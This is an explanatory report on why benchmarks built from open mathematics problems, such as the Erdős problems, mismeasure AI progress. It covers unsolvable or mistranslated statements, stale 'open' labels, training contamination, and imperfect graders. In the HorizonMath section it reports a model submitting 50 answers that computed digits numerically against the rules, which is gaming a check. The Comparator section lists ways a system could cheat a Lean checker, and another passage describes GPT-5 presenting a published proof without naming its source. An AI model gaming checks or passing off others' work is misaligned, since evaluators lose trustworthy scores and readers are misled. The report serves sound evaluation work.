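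Problem 1, which dates from 1931, concerns sets of n positive whole numbers in which every selection of numbers has a different total. The powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) form such a set. The problem asks how small the largest number, N, can be. Erdős conjectured that N is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. In an attempt that went over the benchmark's budget, Astra disproved this by showing that for any fraction, however small, there are sets with N below that fraction of 2ⁿ. No single set could disprove the conjecture, because its N would still be above some smaller fraction of 2ⁿ. A verifier that examines one set at a time therefore could not have accepted the disproof.

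If a benchmark accepts only proofs, a false conjecture has no acceptable answer, and false conjectures are common enough to matter. By 17 October 2026, mathematicians and AI systems had proved 336 of the statements in the database of Erdős problems and disproved 139 (Willems, *Erdős problems in the AI era*). If a benchmark had listed those 475 statements and accepted only proofs, 29% of its items would have been unsolvable. A benchmark that checks answers in Lean requires a model to write its whole argument in Lean, which can take far longer than finding the argument.

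### Ambiguous and wrongly translated statements

The prove-or-disprove format does not ensure that the formal statement is the intended one. Goldbach's conjecture, for instance, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If the person who wrote it in Lean forgot the words "greater than 2", a model could disprove the statement by showing that 2 is not the sum of two primes. The checker would accept the disproof, but Goldbach's conjecture would still be open. As *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes, acceptance by a proof checker does not establish that the formal statement captures what people meant.

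The effect on the maximum score depends on whether the benchmark accepts disproofs. If it accepted only proofs, the faulty Goldbach item would be unsolvable and would lower the reachable maximum by one. If it also accepted disproofs, the item would be trivial to solve, so the maximum would stay the same and scores would be too high. Evaluators may find the mistake sooner in the second case, because somebody is likely to look closely when a model resolves a famous conjecture in ten lines.

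Sometimes the original wording is unclear. One part of Erdős problem 741 uses the word "density", meaning the proportion of whole numbers that belong to a set, but mathematicians define density in several ways. Adamczewski and Bloom report that an AI agent disproved the statement for exact density and proved it for upper density, while the version for lower density remained open. The item's status therefore depends on which definition the benchmark's makers choose.

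Problem 728 was also vague. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) recounts that a user named Barreto submitted a solution to one reading of the problem before it was clear which reading Erdős had intended. Participants in the website's forum then agreed on a reading, and on 5 January 2026 Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro to extend the argument to it. This worked, and 728 became the first Erdős problem that mathematicians recognised as solved autonomously by AI. People on a forum can clarify a problem's wording during the work, but a benchmark with a fixed formal statement would have accepted or rejected the first solution according to the reading its makers had chosen.

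Few problems are known to be ambiguous. Willems counts 11 among the 1,221 in the Erdős database. For FrontierMath Erdős, when a problem contained several questions, Bloom chose one, usually the hardest. Fifty of the 68 formal statements came from an existing public library. Epoch AI had AI write the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) still warns that errors may remain. The risk of error also depends on the subject. *OEIS Open* (2026), a benchmark of 492 conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, describes its risk as relatively low because the statements involve only whole numbers and elementary operations. A conjecture in geometry may rest on a long chain of definitions, and a mistake in any of them changes its meaning.

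### Statements that the axioms do not settle

Even a precisely stated conjecture may have neither a proof nor a disproof. Every proof starts from axioms, and most mathematicians use a standard list called ZFC (Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice). A statement that can be neither proved nor disproved from these axioms is called independent of ZFC.

The best-known example is the continuum hypothesis. There are more real numbers than whole numbers, although both sets are infinite, and the hypothesis says that no set has a size in between. In 1938 Kurt Gödel described a restricted universe of sets in which all the axioms of ZFC hold and the hypothesis is true. A disproof from the axioms would also apply in that universe, so there can be no disproof. In 1963 Paul Cohen found a way to build universes in which the axioms hold and the hypothesis is false, so there can be no proof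 either. (Both results assume that ZFC does not contradict itself.) Lean's foundations are somewhat stronger than ZFC, but they do not settle the question either. The continuum hypothesis would therefore be unsolvable in a prove-or-disprove benchmark, which does not accept a proof of independence even though such a proof is a complete answer.

Independence can imply that a statement of the form "no counterexample exists" is true. For example, if Goldbach's conjecture is independent of ZFC, it is true. A computer can check any given even number by trying every pair of smaller primes to see whether one pair adds up to it. If the conjecture were false, some even number would fail this check, and writing out the failed check would give a disproof in ZFC, which independence rules out. So if the conjecture is independent, a search for a counterexample will fail because there is none, and a search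 for a proof from the ZFC axioms will fail because no such proof exists.

The logician Harvey Friedman calls such statements "provably falsifiable" and gives Fermat's Last Theorem as an example in *Provably Falsifiable Propositions* (2015). The definition requires ZFC to prove that the statement is refutable if it is false. By the argument above, a ZFC proof that Goldbach's conjecture cannot be disproved would yield a proof of the conjecture. Nobody could therefore use ZFC to show that a benchmark item of this kind is unsolvable because of independence. Stronger axioms might settle the matter, but FrontierMath Erdős accepts only proofs that use no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

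The same reasoning applies in reverse to an item that asks for a finite object with a property a computer can check. If ZFC cannot settle whether such an object exists, then none exists, because checking one would prove its existence. The item is then unsolvable, but ZFC cannot prove this. The argument does not extend to every conjecture. No finite calculation could exhibit a set larger than the set of integers but smaller than the set of real numbers, and no single number could refute a claim that infinitely many primes have some property. Knowing that such a statement is independent of ZFC would not be enough to determine whether it is true.

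Some items in FrontierMath Erdős carry a specific risk of independence:

- **Problem 595** asks whether a certain infinite network exists. It must contain no four points that are all joined to one another, and it must not be a union of countably many networks without triangles. Saharon Shelah proved that the existence of such a network is consistent with the axioms, as *Infinite K_4-free graphs are the union of triangle-free countable graphs* records. That rules out a disproof from ZFC, so the item is solvable only if there is a proof.
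- **Problem 508** asks how many colours are needed to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. The answer is 5, 6 or 7, and the benchmark has a separate item for each. Adamczewski and Bloom note that the answer may be independent of ZFC, in which case at least two of the three items would be unsolvable.

A poor choice of formal statement can also make a problem depend on the axioms. Vaught's conjecture in logic concerns how many different countable structures can satisfy a given theory. In one form, the conjecture is that this number is either at most the number of whole numbers or equal to the number of real numbers. If the continuum hypothesis is true, nothing lies between those two sizes, and this form of the conjecture is trivially true. ZFC cannot disprove the continuum hypothesis, so it cannot disprove this form of the conjecture either. *OpenFrontiers*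 (2026), a collection of open research problems with its own benchmark, rejected the conjecture during review because the formal version that had been found followed trivially from the continuum hypothesis.

Known cases of independence are rare. In Willems's tally, 3 of the 1,221 Erdős problems are independent of ZFC, another 3 are known to have no proof in ZFC, and 6 are known to have no disproof, for a total of about 1% of the database. Mathematicians know that the axioms settle another 8 problems. Huschenbeth (2026) suggests that one of these, problem 580, is still open because the computation that would decide it is far too large to run. Another 593 problems are marked as open, and nobody has shown whether the axioms settle them.

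## How reliable is the label "open"?

The label "open" usually means that whoever maintains the list searched for a solution and found none. Being certain that a problem is open would require knowing every published argument, under any title and in any language. Some problems labelled open were answered in print decades ago, and a benchmark drawn from the list can include them.

### How the Erdős problems website assigns a status

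Erdős wrote more than 1,500 papers and scattered questions through them and his letters. In early 2023 Thomas Bloom began collecting these questions for his own use because he found it hard to keep track of which ones people had solved and which they had forgotten, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. He put a couple of hundred on a website, which listed 1,221 by October 2026.

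In the site's FAQ, Bloom says that a problem qualifies if Erdős included it in a published list of problems or offered money for a solution. Other problems normally have to make sense and be interesting on their own, which excludes a remark like "can this be improved?" at the end of a technical lemma. Readers can get a problem's status updated by commenting below it or emailing Bloom. Bloom also says that the database is not up to date, and he advises readers to search the literature themselves before they put serious effort into a problem.

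A problem's status can change long after the problem is solved. Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems on the site went from open to solved, but Quanta Magazine notes that mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier.

Mathematicians have lost time on problems labelled "open" that had already been solved. Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician on leave from Columbia University to work for OpenAI, thought about problem 490 as a graduate student and recommended it to other students as a beautiful question. He eventually found the solution in a 1976 paper titled "On a problem of P. Erdős", which doesn't indicate which problem it solves. Sawhney and Mark Sellke tell this story in their chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025). They write that "open" means, in practice, that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a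 published solution and failed to find one.

### The ten problems of October 2025

According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, Sawhney came across problem 339 on the website in October 2025 and thought it looked too approachable to still be open. He gave GPT-5 Pro a screenshot of the page, and the model found a published solution on the first try. A person would have struggled to find it, because the problem comes from a 100-page paper full of other problems, which about 700 later works cite.

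Sawhney then worked with Sellke, who had recently joined OpenAI, to run GPT-5 on every problem the site listed as open. They gave the model a link or a screenshot and told it to search for a solution despite the label. They found published solutions to 10 problems, including 339, and noteworthy partial results on 10 others.

Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, announced on social media that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" and wrote that labelling a problem "open" meant only that he was personally "unaware of a paper which solves it" (Nusca, 2025, *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*). Weil's post soon disappeared, and OpenAI staff who had spread it apologised.

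The searches were still impressive, because some solutions were very well hidden. Problem 515 is about whether certain integrals of a function stay finite along some path to infinity. A 1984 paper proved something more general, in different terms, without mentioning Erdős or the question. Christian Pommerenke answered problem 1043 in 1961 in a side comment between two theorems, and even the paper's reviewer for MathSciNet, a standard reference database, overlooked it. Most of the argument was in an earlier paper in German.

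Problem 707 was never open at all. Marshall Hall had published a counterexample in 1947, decades before Erdős posed the question.

After these discoveries, Bloom, Terence Tao and others began to report failed searches on the site as well. Sawhney and Sellke call such a report a "soft certificate" that no published solution is likely to exist. Its reliability depends on how often a search finds a solution that does exist, and a second sweep of the database soon gave some indication of that rate.

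### A sweep of 700 problems

In the first week of December 2025, a team led by Google DeepMind ran an AI system called Aletheia on the 700 problems that the site then listed as open. Aletheia is a mathematics agent built on the company's Gemini Deep Think model, and it includes a model-based check of its own answers. That check left 212 candidates for mathematicians to grade. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, reported the results in January and revised them in February:

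| Verdict on the candidate answer | Number |
|---|---|
| Wrong | 137 |
| Correct, but for a misread or faulty statement | 50 |
| Correct, but the solution was already in print | 9 |
| Correct and apparently new | 4 |
| No clear verdict | 12 |
| **Total** | **212** |

Of the 63 correct answers, 50 did not answer the intended question, usually because a technical term has several accepted meanings and Aletheia was not given the one the website uses. Some problem statements were also faulty. Erdős misstated problem 75 in one of his papers, and the website copied it accurately. Aletheia solved the problem as written, which was not trivial, but Erdős had meant to ask something else.

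Aletheia found the existing publication for five of the nine problems that had solutions in print. It worked out solutions to the other four, and people later found solutions to those in the literature. Problem 397 is a variant of a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. A 1981 paper answers problem 1089 in an offhand remark, and its authors seem not to have noticed that they had settled one of Erdős's questions.

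Even the four new solutions need qualifying. Two of them settle only one part of a problem with several parts, and a third follows immediately from known results. The team had at one point counted nine new solutions. The count fell as they searched further, consulted outside experts and heard from readers after publication, always because an earlier solution turned up in the literature and never because of a mathematical mistake. Feng and colleagues found that checking whether a solution was new took longer than checking whether it was right. They consider it plausible that people had also found the remaining four solutions years ago and never thought them worth publishing. They conclude that the problems had stayed open through "obscurity rather than difficulty".

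*From Solvers to Research* objects to turning these results into a success rate of 13 in 700, or 1.9%, because the 13 include solutions that Aletheia merely looked up and because nobody has independently checked that the 700 problems were open. Counting only the apparently new solutions gives 4 in 700, or 0.6%, but this rate still assumes that all 700 problems were open.

The sweep also provides a rough test of the soft certificate. GPT-5 had searched for published solutions to every open problem only weeks earlier and had found ten. The Aletheia sweep found nine more, all for problems numbered 1105 or lower. The site had 1,105 problems at the end of October, so GPT-5 had probably searched for these nine solutions and missed them. If so, it found at most 10 of 19 published solutions, or about half. Suppose that 5% of open problems have a published solution and that a search finds half of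 these. After a failed search, the chance that a given problem has one is still 0.025/0.975, or about 2.6%. A second search with a similar model would probably reduce this chance by less, since it would tend to miss the same hard-to-find papers.

Labels can also stay wrong because people who know of a solution have not yet announced it. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto posted a proof of problem 333 that he and Liam Price had obtained from GPT-5.2. He believed it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved on its own before any human. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had resolved it in a paper published in 1977, and Barreto wrote that he had "fallen for this twice now". Aletheia had found that solution earlier in December, but the DeepMind team was holding back its results until it had finished checking them.

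According to Scientific American, AI tools helped change the status of about 100 Erdős problems to solved between October 2025 and February 2026, mostly through literature search. *From Solvers to Research* analyses an extract from a public register of such contributions that Tao started. The extract lists 77 problems under literature search. Another category contains 24 problems for which AI produced a solution with little human help and someone later found comparable work in the literature.

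### Treating a status as a dated claim

Most lists of open problems lack a forum as busy as the Erdős site's. *OpenFrontiers* gathers 12,151 problem records from 62 such collections, 93% of them in mathematics. As of 10 October 2026, it labels 50.7% of the records open and 46.0% unassessed. Most of the rest are partly solved.

"Unassessed" mainly covers old workshop lists and backlogs of candidate problems. The American Institute of Mathematics, for instance, publishes lists of questions that came up at its workshops. These lists show that participants considered a question open at the time, but not whether it has been solved since. *OpenFrontiers* therefore marks 3,465 of the institute's 3,470 records as unassessed.

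The compilers of this collection have not checked its status labels either. Each label, including "open", records what the source claimed on a stated date. The 50.7% is therefore the share of records whose sources call them open. It is a share of records rather than distinct problems, because a famous conjecture can appear in several collections and the compilers did not merge the copies.

The compilers checked more carefully for the benchmark that accompanies the collection. It contains 200 mathematics problems stated in Lean, of which 110 were solved in 2026 and 90 are still open. When they reviewed an earlier version with 90 problems, which specialists in this kind of work had put together only months before, they had to correct the status of six, or nearly 7%. They removed one supposedly new result because the answer was already in the literature, and another because someone had refuted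 the solution. The other four were listed as open but had been solved in 2026.

### Solving a problem or finding its solution

The same benchmark shows how much difference access to published solutions makes. *OpenFrontiers* tested seven AI agents on 40 of the recently solved problems. Each agent had three hours per problem and had to submit a proof in Lean. It worked under three conditions:

- **Closed book:** the agent had no access to outside sources.
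- **Frozen retrieval:** it could search research papers, Wikipedia and a mathematics forum, but only in versions from before 6 January 2026, when none of the solutions was public.
- **Live web:** it could search the internet as it stood.

Many agents gave up within minutes, so the experimenters ran a second round in which they kept resuming each session until time ran out or the agent stalled. The best agent, GPT-6.1-sol, then solved 7 of the 40 problems with a closed book, 5 with frozen retrieval and 27 with the live web. Access to older literature evidently did not help. Across all agents and both rounds, the agent had fetched a page with the solution or a link to it in 167 of the 181 successes with live web access. Agents could find a complete Lean proof online for 34 of the 40 problems.

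A DeepMind agent had already solved Erdős problem 152, and the Lean proof had been public since April. Without the live web, all 28 attempts by the seven agents failed. With it, 11 of 14 attempts succeeded, each after the agent opened the problem's page on the Erdős site or its discussion thread, which links to the proof.

The agents would probably have scored higher in the closed-book condition with more time or without having to write in Lean. But the time limit and the Lean requirement were the same in all three conditions, so they can't explain the jump from 5 to 27.

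If the benchmark's makers had not heard about the 40 solutions and had listed all the problems as open, GPT-6.1-sol would have seemed to solve 68% of a set of open research problems, when its closed-book score was 18%. The first successes on a real list are especially likely to be retrieved rather than new, because a system that can search will usually find a forgotten solution more easily than it can prove something new. Adamczewski and Bloom also remark that many of the Erdős problems AI has solved were ones that mathematicians had forgotten until the website popularised them.

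Correcting the labels changes the scores even if no system has changed. Imagine a list of 100 problems, 10 of which have forgotten solutions. A system with web access finds 8 of these solutions and solves 2 problems that really are open, for a score of 10%. When the makers discover the error and remove the 10 problems, the system's score falls to 2 out of 90, or 2.2%, and the test looks much harder. A system without web access that had solved only those 2 open problems would go from 2.0% to 2.2%, making the test look slightly easier.

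The number of open problems also understates progress when the list keeps growing. The Erdős site had 685 open problems out of 1,105 at the end of October 2025. On 17 October 2026, Willems counted 645 open or otherwise unresolved problems out of 1,221. Because Bloom had added 116 problems, the unsolved total fell by only 40 in a year in which the number of solved problems rose by about 156.

FrontierMath Erdős avoids most of these difficulties by fixing its list of 68 conjectures and cutting off network access. Its agents can consult an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers, none later than 2022. These papers could include a forgotten solution, but that seems less likely for these conjectures than for the database as a whole, because Bloom chose them for their interest and difficulty, and specialists tend to notice when someone settles such a question.

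The label may also affect how well a model performs. Quanta Magazine reports that Barreto and Price noticed GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it that a problem had no known answer, so they worded their prompts to make the problems sound easier. This is an observation by two users, not a controlled experiment. *OpenFrontiers* strips the files it gives to the agents of lines that reveal a problem's status, which guards against both this effect and leaks.

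### Solutions that models learned in training

Cutting off a model's internet access does not remove what it learned from its training data. The computer scientists Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan describe such a case in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*. They asked GPT-5 a question they had been curious about for years, on error-correcting codes, which protect data against transmission errors. GPT-5 first gave several faulty arguments for a wrong answer. When they challenged it, it gave an elegant proof of half of the correct answer. They proved the other half themselves and were excited to have settled the question with AI's help. Then they learned that the mathematician Noga Alon had published the complete result nearly three years earlier. GPT-5's proof was exactly the same as Alon's, but the model had not named its source. In a fresh session, GPT-5 Pro could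 name the paper.

Feng and colleagues call this risk "subconscious plagiarism". They read Aletheia's reasoning logs for the four published problems it had solved on its own and found no sign that it had copied the known solutions. They concede that it could still have absorbed those solutions in training, directly or through some intermediate text, without the logs showing it. A proof checker can't detect this, because a memorised proof is as valid as a new one.

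One precaution is to use problems whose solutions nobody has published. In February 2026 eleven mathematicians did this with First Proof, a set of ten problems whose solutions they had kept private. They tested the questions on language models beforehand to check that no answers were in the training data. Even so, people soon found a partial proof of one problem online. The Fields medallist Martin Hairer had put it on his website and overlooked it when he chose the problem, and an internet archive had kept a copy.

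Problems that really are open when a benchmark appears may be solved later, and the solutions may enter a model's training data. Evaluators usually deal with this by scoring the model only on problems first solved after its training cutoff, the date after which its training data contain nothing new. They need to know both dates, and they will have the wrong solution date if an earlier publication has been forgotten.

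A company may have an AI-generated solution long before the public does. Of the 110 solved problems in the *OpenFrontiers* benchmark, 55 have solutions whose key mathematics is credited to an AI system, and OpenAI's models contributed to 46 of those. A later model from the same company might have learned from such a solution before it was published. *OpenFrontiers* therefore also excludes, for each model, any problem that an earlier model from the same developer solved.

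These exclusions leave few problems. Of the 40 solved problems in the experiment, 15 remain for an OpenAI model with a cutoff at the end of June 2026, and 30 for an Anthropic model with the same cutoff. Only 5 remain for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which has a September cutoff. In closed-book tests, GPT-6.1-sol solved 4 of its 15 problems (27%) and Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved 3 of its 30 (10%). This 17-point gap has a standard error of about 13 points, so it could easily be due to chance, and the models were also tested on different sets of problems. A fair comparison would use only problems eligible for both.

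FrontierMath Erdős has not needed a dated subset so far. All 68 conjectures were still open in August 2026, and none of the models evaluated by late October had a published cutoff later than June. For later models, Epoch AI proposes dropping the conjectures solved before a model's cutoff and comparing all models on the rest. Dropping the 17 that people and AI systems had solved by 29 October would leave 51.

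The 17 dropped conjectures are all known to be solvable, so any unsolvable ones would remain among the 51 and make up a larger share. If 10 of the 68 conjectures were unsolvable, for example, the highest possible score would fall from 85% (58 of 68) to 80% (41 of 51). The remaining solvable conjectures are probably also harder on average, since nobody had solved them by then. A new model could therefore score lower on the 51 than an equally capable model would have scored on the full list in August.

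## How can an answer be graded when nobody has the key?

Even when every problem on a list is open, evaluators have to decide whether a submitted solution is right. A program can test the number or object that a system submits, a proof checker can verify a formal proof, or other AI models can judge the argument. Expert referees can also grade solutions, as they did for First Proof, but they have to review a new set of solutions for every new system.

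All these methods reject some correct solutions and accept some wrong ones, in very different proportions. Let p be the share of items that a system really solves. Let s be the share of its correct solutions that the check accepts, and let f be the share of the other items on which the check accepts a wrong solution. The expected score is

s·p + f·(1 − p)

Suppose a system solves a share p of the problems, and the check accepts a share s of correct answers and a share f of wrong ones. With a perfect check, s is 1 and f is 0, so the score equals p. Otherwise, a system that solves nothing scores f and a system that solves everything scores s. Unsolvable problems also change the maximum. If a fifth of the problems are unsolvable, s is 0.7 and f is 0.05, a system that solves everything solvable scores 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 57%. An evaluator who sees scores level off at 57% can't tell from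 the scores alone whether the systems, the problems or the check is responsible.

### Numbers and objects that a program can test

Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, describe HorizonMath, a benchmark of 113 problems in mathematics and physics (an earlier version had 101). Ten of them have known solutions and serve for calibration. The other 103 are unsolved. Programs check three kinds of answer:

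- **Closed forms.** The system has to find an exact formula for a constant that is known only as a decimal. The program evaluates the formula and compares it with a reference value to 20 digits, or fewer if fewer are reliably known.
- **Improved bounds.** The system has to beat a published record. In one problem it arranges 128 thin triangles so that they cover as little area as possible. The record was 0.1148, and GPT-5.4 Pro got it down to 0.1091.
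- **New constructions.** The system has to produce an object that nobody has found. One example is a set of three 10-by-10 grids in which each digit appears once in every row and column, and laying any two grids over each other gives all 100 pairs of digits.

For constructions and bounds like the triangle record, the program tests the required properties directly, so an accepted answer is almost certainly right. Some of these items may still be unsolvable, for instance because the published record is already the best possible.

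An accepted closed form is less certain. One problem asks for a formula for an integral whose value is about 1.77425. GPT-5.4 Pro submitted Γ(1/4)²/(8√π) + Γ(3/4)²/√π, where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of factorials to fractions. The formula agrees with the integral to 140 digits, but no number of matching digits proves that two quantities are equal. A well-known example is e^(π√163), which differs from the whole number 262,537,412,640,768,744 by less than one part in 10²⁹. A program that compared the two to 20 digits would wrongly accept the whole number as the exact value.

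If a system tried a billion unrelated formulas, the chance of one matching 20 digits by accident would be only about one in a hundred billion. But near misses like e^(π√163) have a mathematical reason, and comparing digits can't distinguish them from true equalities. Wang and colleagues therefore treat accepted formulas as strong conjectures until someone proves them. For the integral, they also give a derivation, which proves the formula.

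A much bigger problem is that a system can produce the right digits without finding a formula, for instance by writing a program that evaluates the original integral numerically. HorizonMath forbids this and uses a language model to check every submission for violations. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's programming tool Codex, officially solved 10 of the 113 problems, and another 50 of its submissions had the right digits but broke the rules. Without the check, it would have scored 53% instead of 9%. The same model outside Codex, at its highest effort setting, has the top official score, with 13 problems solved (11.5%) and only 16 submissions rejected. Without the check, it would have come second with 26%.

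Wang and colleagues concede that the compliance check may miss a subtle loophole or reject a valid formula with an unusual form. They had experts verify the six solutions to unsolved problems, so those successes are fairly reliable. The other seven successes in the top score were on calibration problems.

### Comparing a trusted statement with an untrusted proof

A formal proof in Lean avoids most of these difficulties because the check covers the whole argument. FrontierMath Erdős checks submissions with Comparator, a program from the organisation that develops Lean. Adamczewski and Bloom describe how it handles a submission that may be trying to cheat:

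1. Comparator compiles the evaluator's statement and the system's proof separately, in a sealed-off environment.
2. It checks that the submission proves exactly the same statement, and that every definition the statement relies on is unchanged. Otherwise a system could redefine "prime" so that a conjecture about primes becomes trivial.
3. It checks that the proof uses no axioms beyond Lean's standard three. Otherwise a system could simply assume the conjecture.
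4. It runs the entire proof again through Lean's kernel, the core program that verifies each logical step. Otherwise a system could switch that verification off while compiling its own proof.

The evaluator still has to trust the kernel, Comparator and the sealed environment. But Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions that Lean has had a soundness bug, the kind of fault that can make it accept a false proof. Epoch AI assumes that more bugs exist but expects wrongly accepted proofs to be extremely rare and easy to recognise.

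Changing the checker slightly lowered Claude Opus 4.8's score on *OEIS Open*, a benchmark of 492 conjectures. An older program called SafeVerify accepted 147 of the model's solutions. When Comparator checked the same submissions, it rejected the solutions to five conjectures whose Lean statements had an unusual defect. It also accepted two proofs that SafeVerify had rejected only because SafeVerify ran out of computing resources. The total fell to 144, lowering the score from 30% to 29%.

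These safeguards work only if the evaluator chooses the statement. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics papers written by AI, about 45% of them with some Lean code. According to a passage from Xena that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes on Mastodon, around 38 of 290 results with Lean code had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw that the code passed Lean's checks could easily think the conjecture itself had been verified.

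A public library of statements written in advance reduces this risk. *Formal Conjectures* (Firsching, Lezeau, Mercuri and colleagues, 2026) describes one such library, from which FrontierMath Erdős took 50 of its statements. The library contains 7,559 statements in Lean, of which 1,642 are open conjectures, 2,923 are solved problems and 2,994 are supporting material such as textbook results and tests of definitions. Contributors have fixed 291 statements that did not match their intended meaning. To find such errors, the maintainers regularly run automated provers on the library. Most of the resulting proofs and disproofs expose a badly translated statement.

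The library also helps settle what a Lean proof of a famous result has established. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, examine OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down in finite time. They argue that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one, so Lean's acceptance gives no assurance that the written argument is right. Such a mismatch would matter to anyone who wants to learn from the paper, but much less for grading, because a benchmark only needs a valid proof of the agreed statement. *Formal Conjectures* reports that OpenAI's Lean proof uses the library's own statement of the problem, with changes only to technical details such as notation.

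### What it costs to formalise a proof

So f is close to zero for a well-translated statement. Lean's weakness is s, because a system may find a correct argument but fail to write it in a form that the checker accepts.

The unit distance problem is an extreme case. The problem is to find how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved Erdős's conjecture about it. The written proof is 18 pages long. Epoch AI reports that a later version in Lean took 1.2 million lines, or about 67,000 for every page. The Lean version was so long mainly because it had to derive from first principles a deep earlier result that the paper could cite but Lean's library didn't contain.

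A typical benchmark budget would not cover a formal proof this long. If a line of Lean takes ten tokens (the word fragments by which companies price a model's output), 1.2 million lines come to 12 million tokens. At $25 per million tokens, writing out the finished proof once would cost $300, which is all that FrontierMath Erdős allows per problem. A shorter formalisation may well exist, but the same $300 would have to cover finding it as well as working out the mathematics.

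The effort required can also depend on exactly which statement the evaluator picks. One form of Erdős's conjecture is that the number of pairs never exceeds n^(1 + C/log log n), for some constant C. OpenAI's proof shows that for infinitely many n the number is at least n^(1 + δ), for some fixed δ > 0. That is more than the disproof needs, since C/log log n shrinks towards zero and eventually falls below δ. *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false* is a Lean proof, based on a one-page argument by Alpöge, of a weaker result that rules out Erdős's bound for every C but does not establish a fixed δ. A benchmark that used Erdős's wording would accept this proof, but the LeanEval benchmark requires a fixed δ and would reject it.

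Problems with known solutions give a rough idea of s. *Formal Conjectures* includes a test of 100 statements that are not open, half research results and half textbook results and supporting statements. Claude Opus 5 proved 68 of them when it could use Lean while working, and 38.6 on average when it had to write the proof in one go. An audit later found that 14 of the 100 statements were unfaithful to their sources, 4 of them so badly that they can't be proved, which caps the score at 96%. The best model therefore failed on 28 statements that do have proofs. Not all of these were failures of formalisation, because the models did not necessarily have the known argument. But the test contains many easy statements, so s could be well below 0.7 for a new research argument.

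On the library's separate test of 100 open conjectures, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two of Google DeepMind's proving systems solved none with modest budgets. The maintainers have since reclassified 17 as solved. Thirteen have formal proofs, one follows from a new result on a related conjecture, and three turned out to have been settled already in the literature.

Scores are far higher where proofs need less background. The conjectures in *OEIS Open* concern sequences of whole numbers, so Lean's library already contains most of what a proof would need. With $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 30%, GPT-5.5 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%. With $200 per conjecture, Claude Fable 5 solved 44% of a random subset of 100. Access to 476,000 mathematics papers made no difference. Many of the solutions disprove the conjecture by computation. For example, the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun conjectured in 2015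 that only 1, 4 and 6 can be written in exactly one way as a certain sum of two prime counts, but a model showed in Lean that 51,156 can too.

Formalisation is probably not the only reason for the gap between 30% here and 3% on FrontierMath Erdős. Bloom chose his conjectures for their difficulty, whereas most of the sequence conjectures have probably received little attention. Some of the sequence conjectures may also be mistranslated, which tends to make them easier. Human reviewers found no such errors in the 44 conjectures that an earlier system had solved, but finding none in a sample that small is compatible with an error rate of up to about 7%.

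The budget also limits the score. On *OEIS Open*, the share of conjectures solved rose by roughly ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in spending, with no clear plateau. At that rate, raising the score from 44% at $200 per conjecture to 100% would cost about $80 million per conjecture. The trend would surely break long before then, if only because some of the conjectures may be unprovable, but the score at $200 is clearly not an estimate of the maximum.

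### Validators and the questions they judge

Most questions people ask can't be written in Lean. The 500 questions in UQ range from mathematics and physics to history and science fiction, so Nie and colleagues use language models to screen the answers.

Language models also helped to choose the questions. Simple rules first cut about three million unanswered questions to 33,916 by keeping only those that were at least two years old, had no answers and had enough views and votes. GPT-4o then tried to answer each one, and o4-mini assessed whether the question was clear, solvable in principle and objective. It also estimated how likely GPT-4o's answer was to be right and how likely an expert was to find an answer. This left 7,685 questions, which human reviewers cut to 500. A question stayed in only if o4-mini rated GPT-4o's answer as probably wrong, so o4-mini's mistakes could shape the test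 before any system took it.

The case for validators is that checking an answer may be easier than finding one. To test this, Nie and colleagues used 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which has an answer key. The model o3 answered 20% of them correctly, but it judged other models' answers correctly 65% of the time without seeing the key. They also found that as models get stronger, they improve faster at judging answers than at answering questions.

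These percentages are less impressive than they look, because the published figures for the main comparison of validators imply that only about 65 of the 500 answers were correct. A validator that rejected every answer would have been right 87% of the time, compared with 85.4% for the best validator tested. The values of s and f are more informative and can be calculated from the same figures. The pipelines in the table check in turn whether the answer fits the question, whether its facts and logic hold up, and whether it is correct. Each stage takes three votes, all of which must be favourable. The last column applies the formula to a system that solves 10% of the items.

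| Validator | Correct answers accepted (s) | Wrong answers accepted (f) | Score when p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, simple prompt | 91% | 89% | 89% |
| o3, simple prompt | 78% | 45% | 48% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, pipeline | 16% | 14% | 14% |
| o3, pipeline | 34% | 11% | 14% |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, pipeline, both must accept | 25% | 6% | 7% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's pipeline is nearly useless for measuring progress, because a system with no correct answers would score 14% and a perfect one 16%. The o3 pipeline is much better, but a perfect system would score only 34% with it. An evaluator who didn't know about this limit would see the score stop at 34% and might conclude that two thirds of the questions were beyond AI or had no answer. These figures are approximate because some of the answer keys in Humanity's Last Exam are wrong.

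### How a weak model can seem to improve

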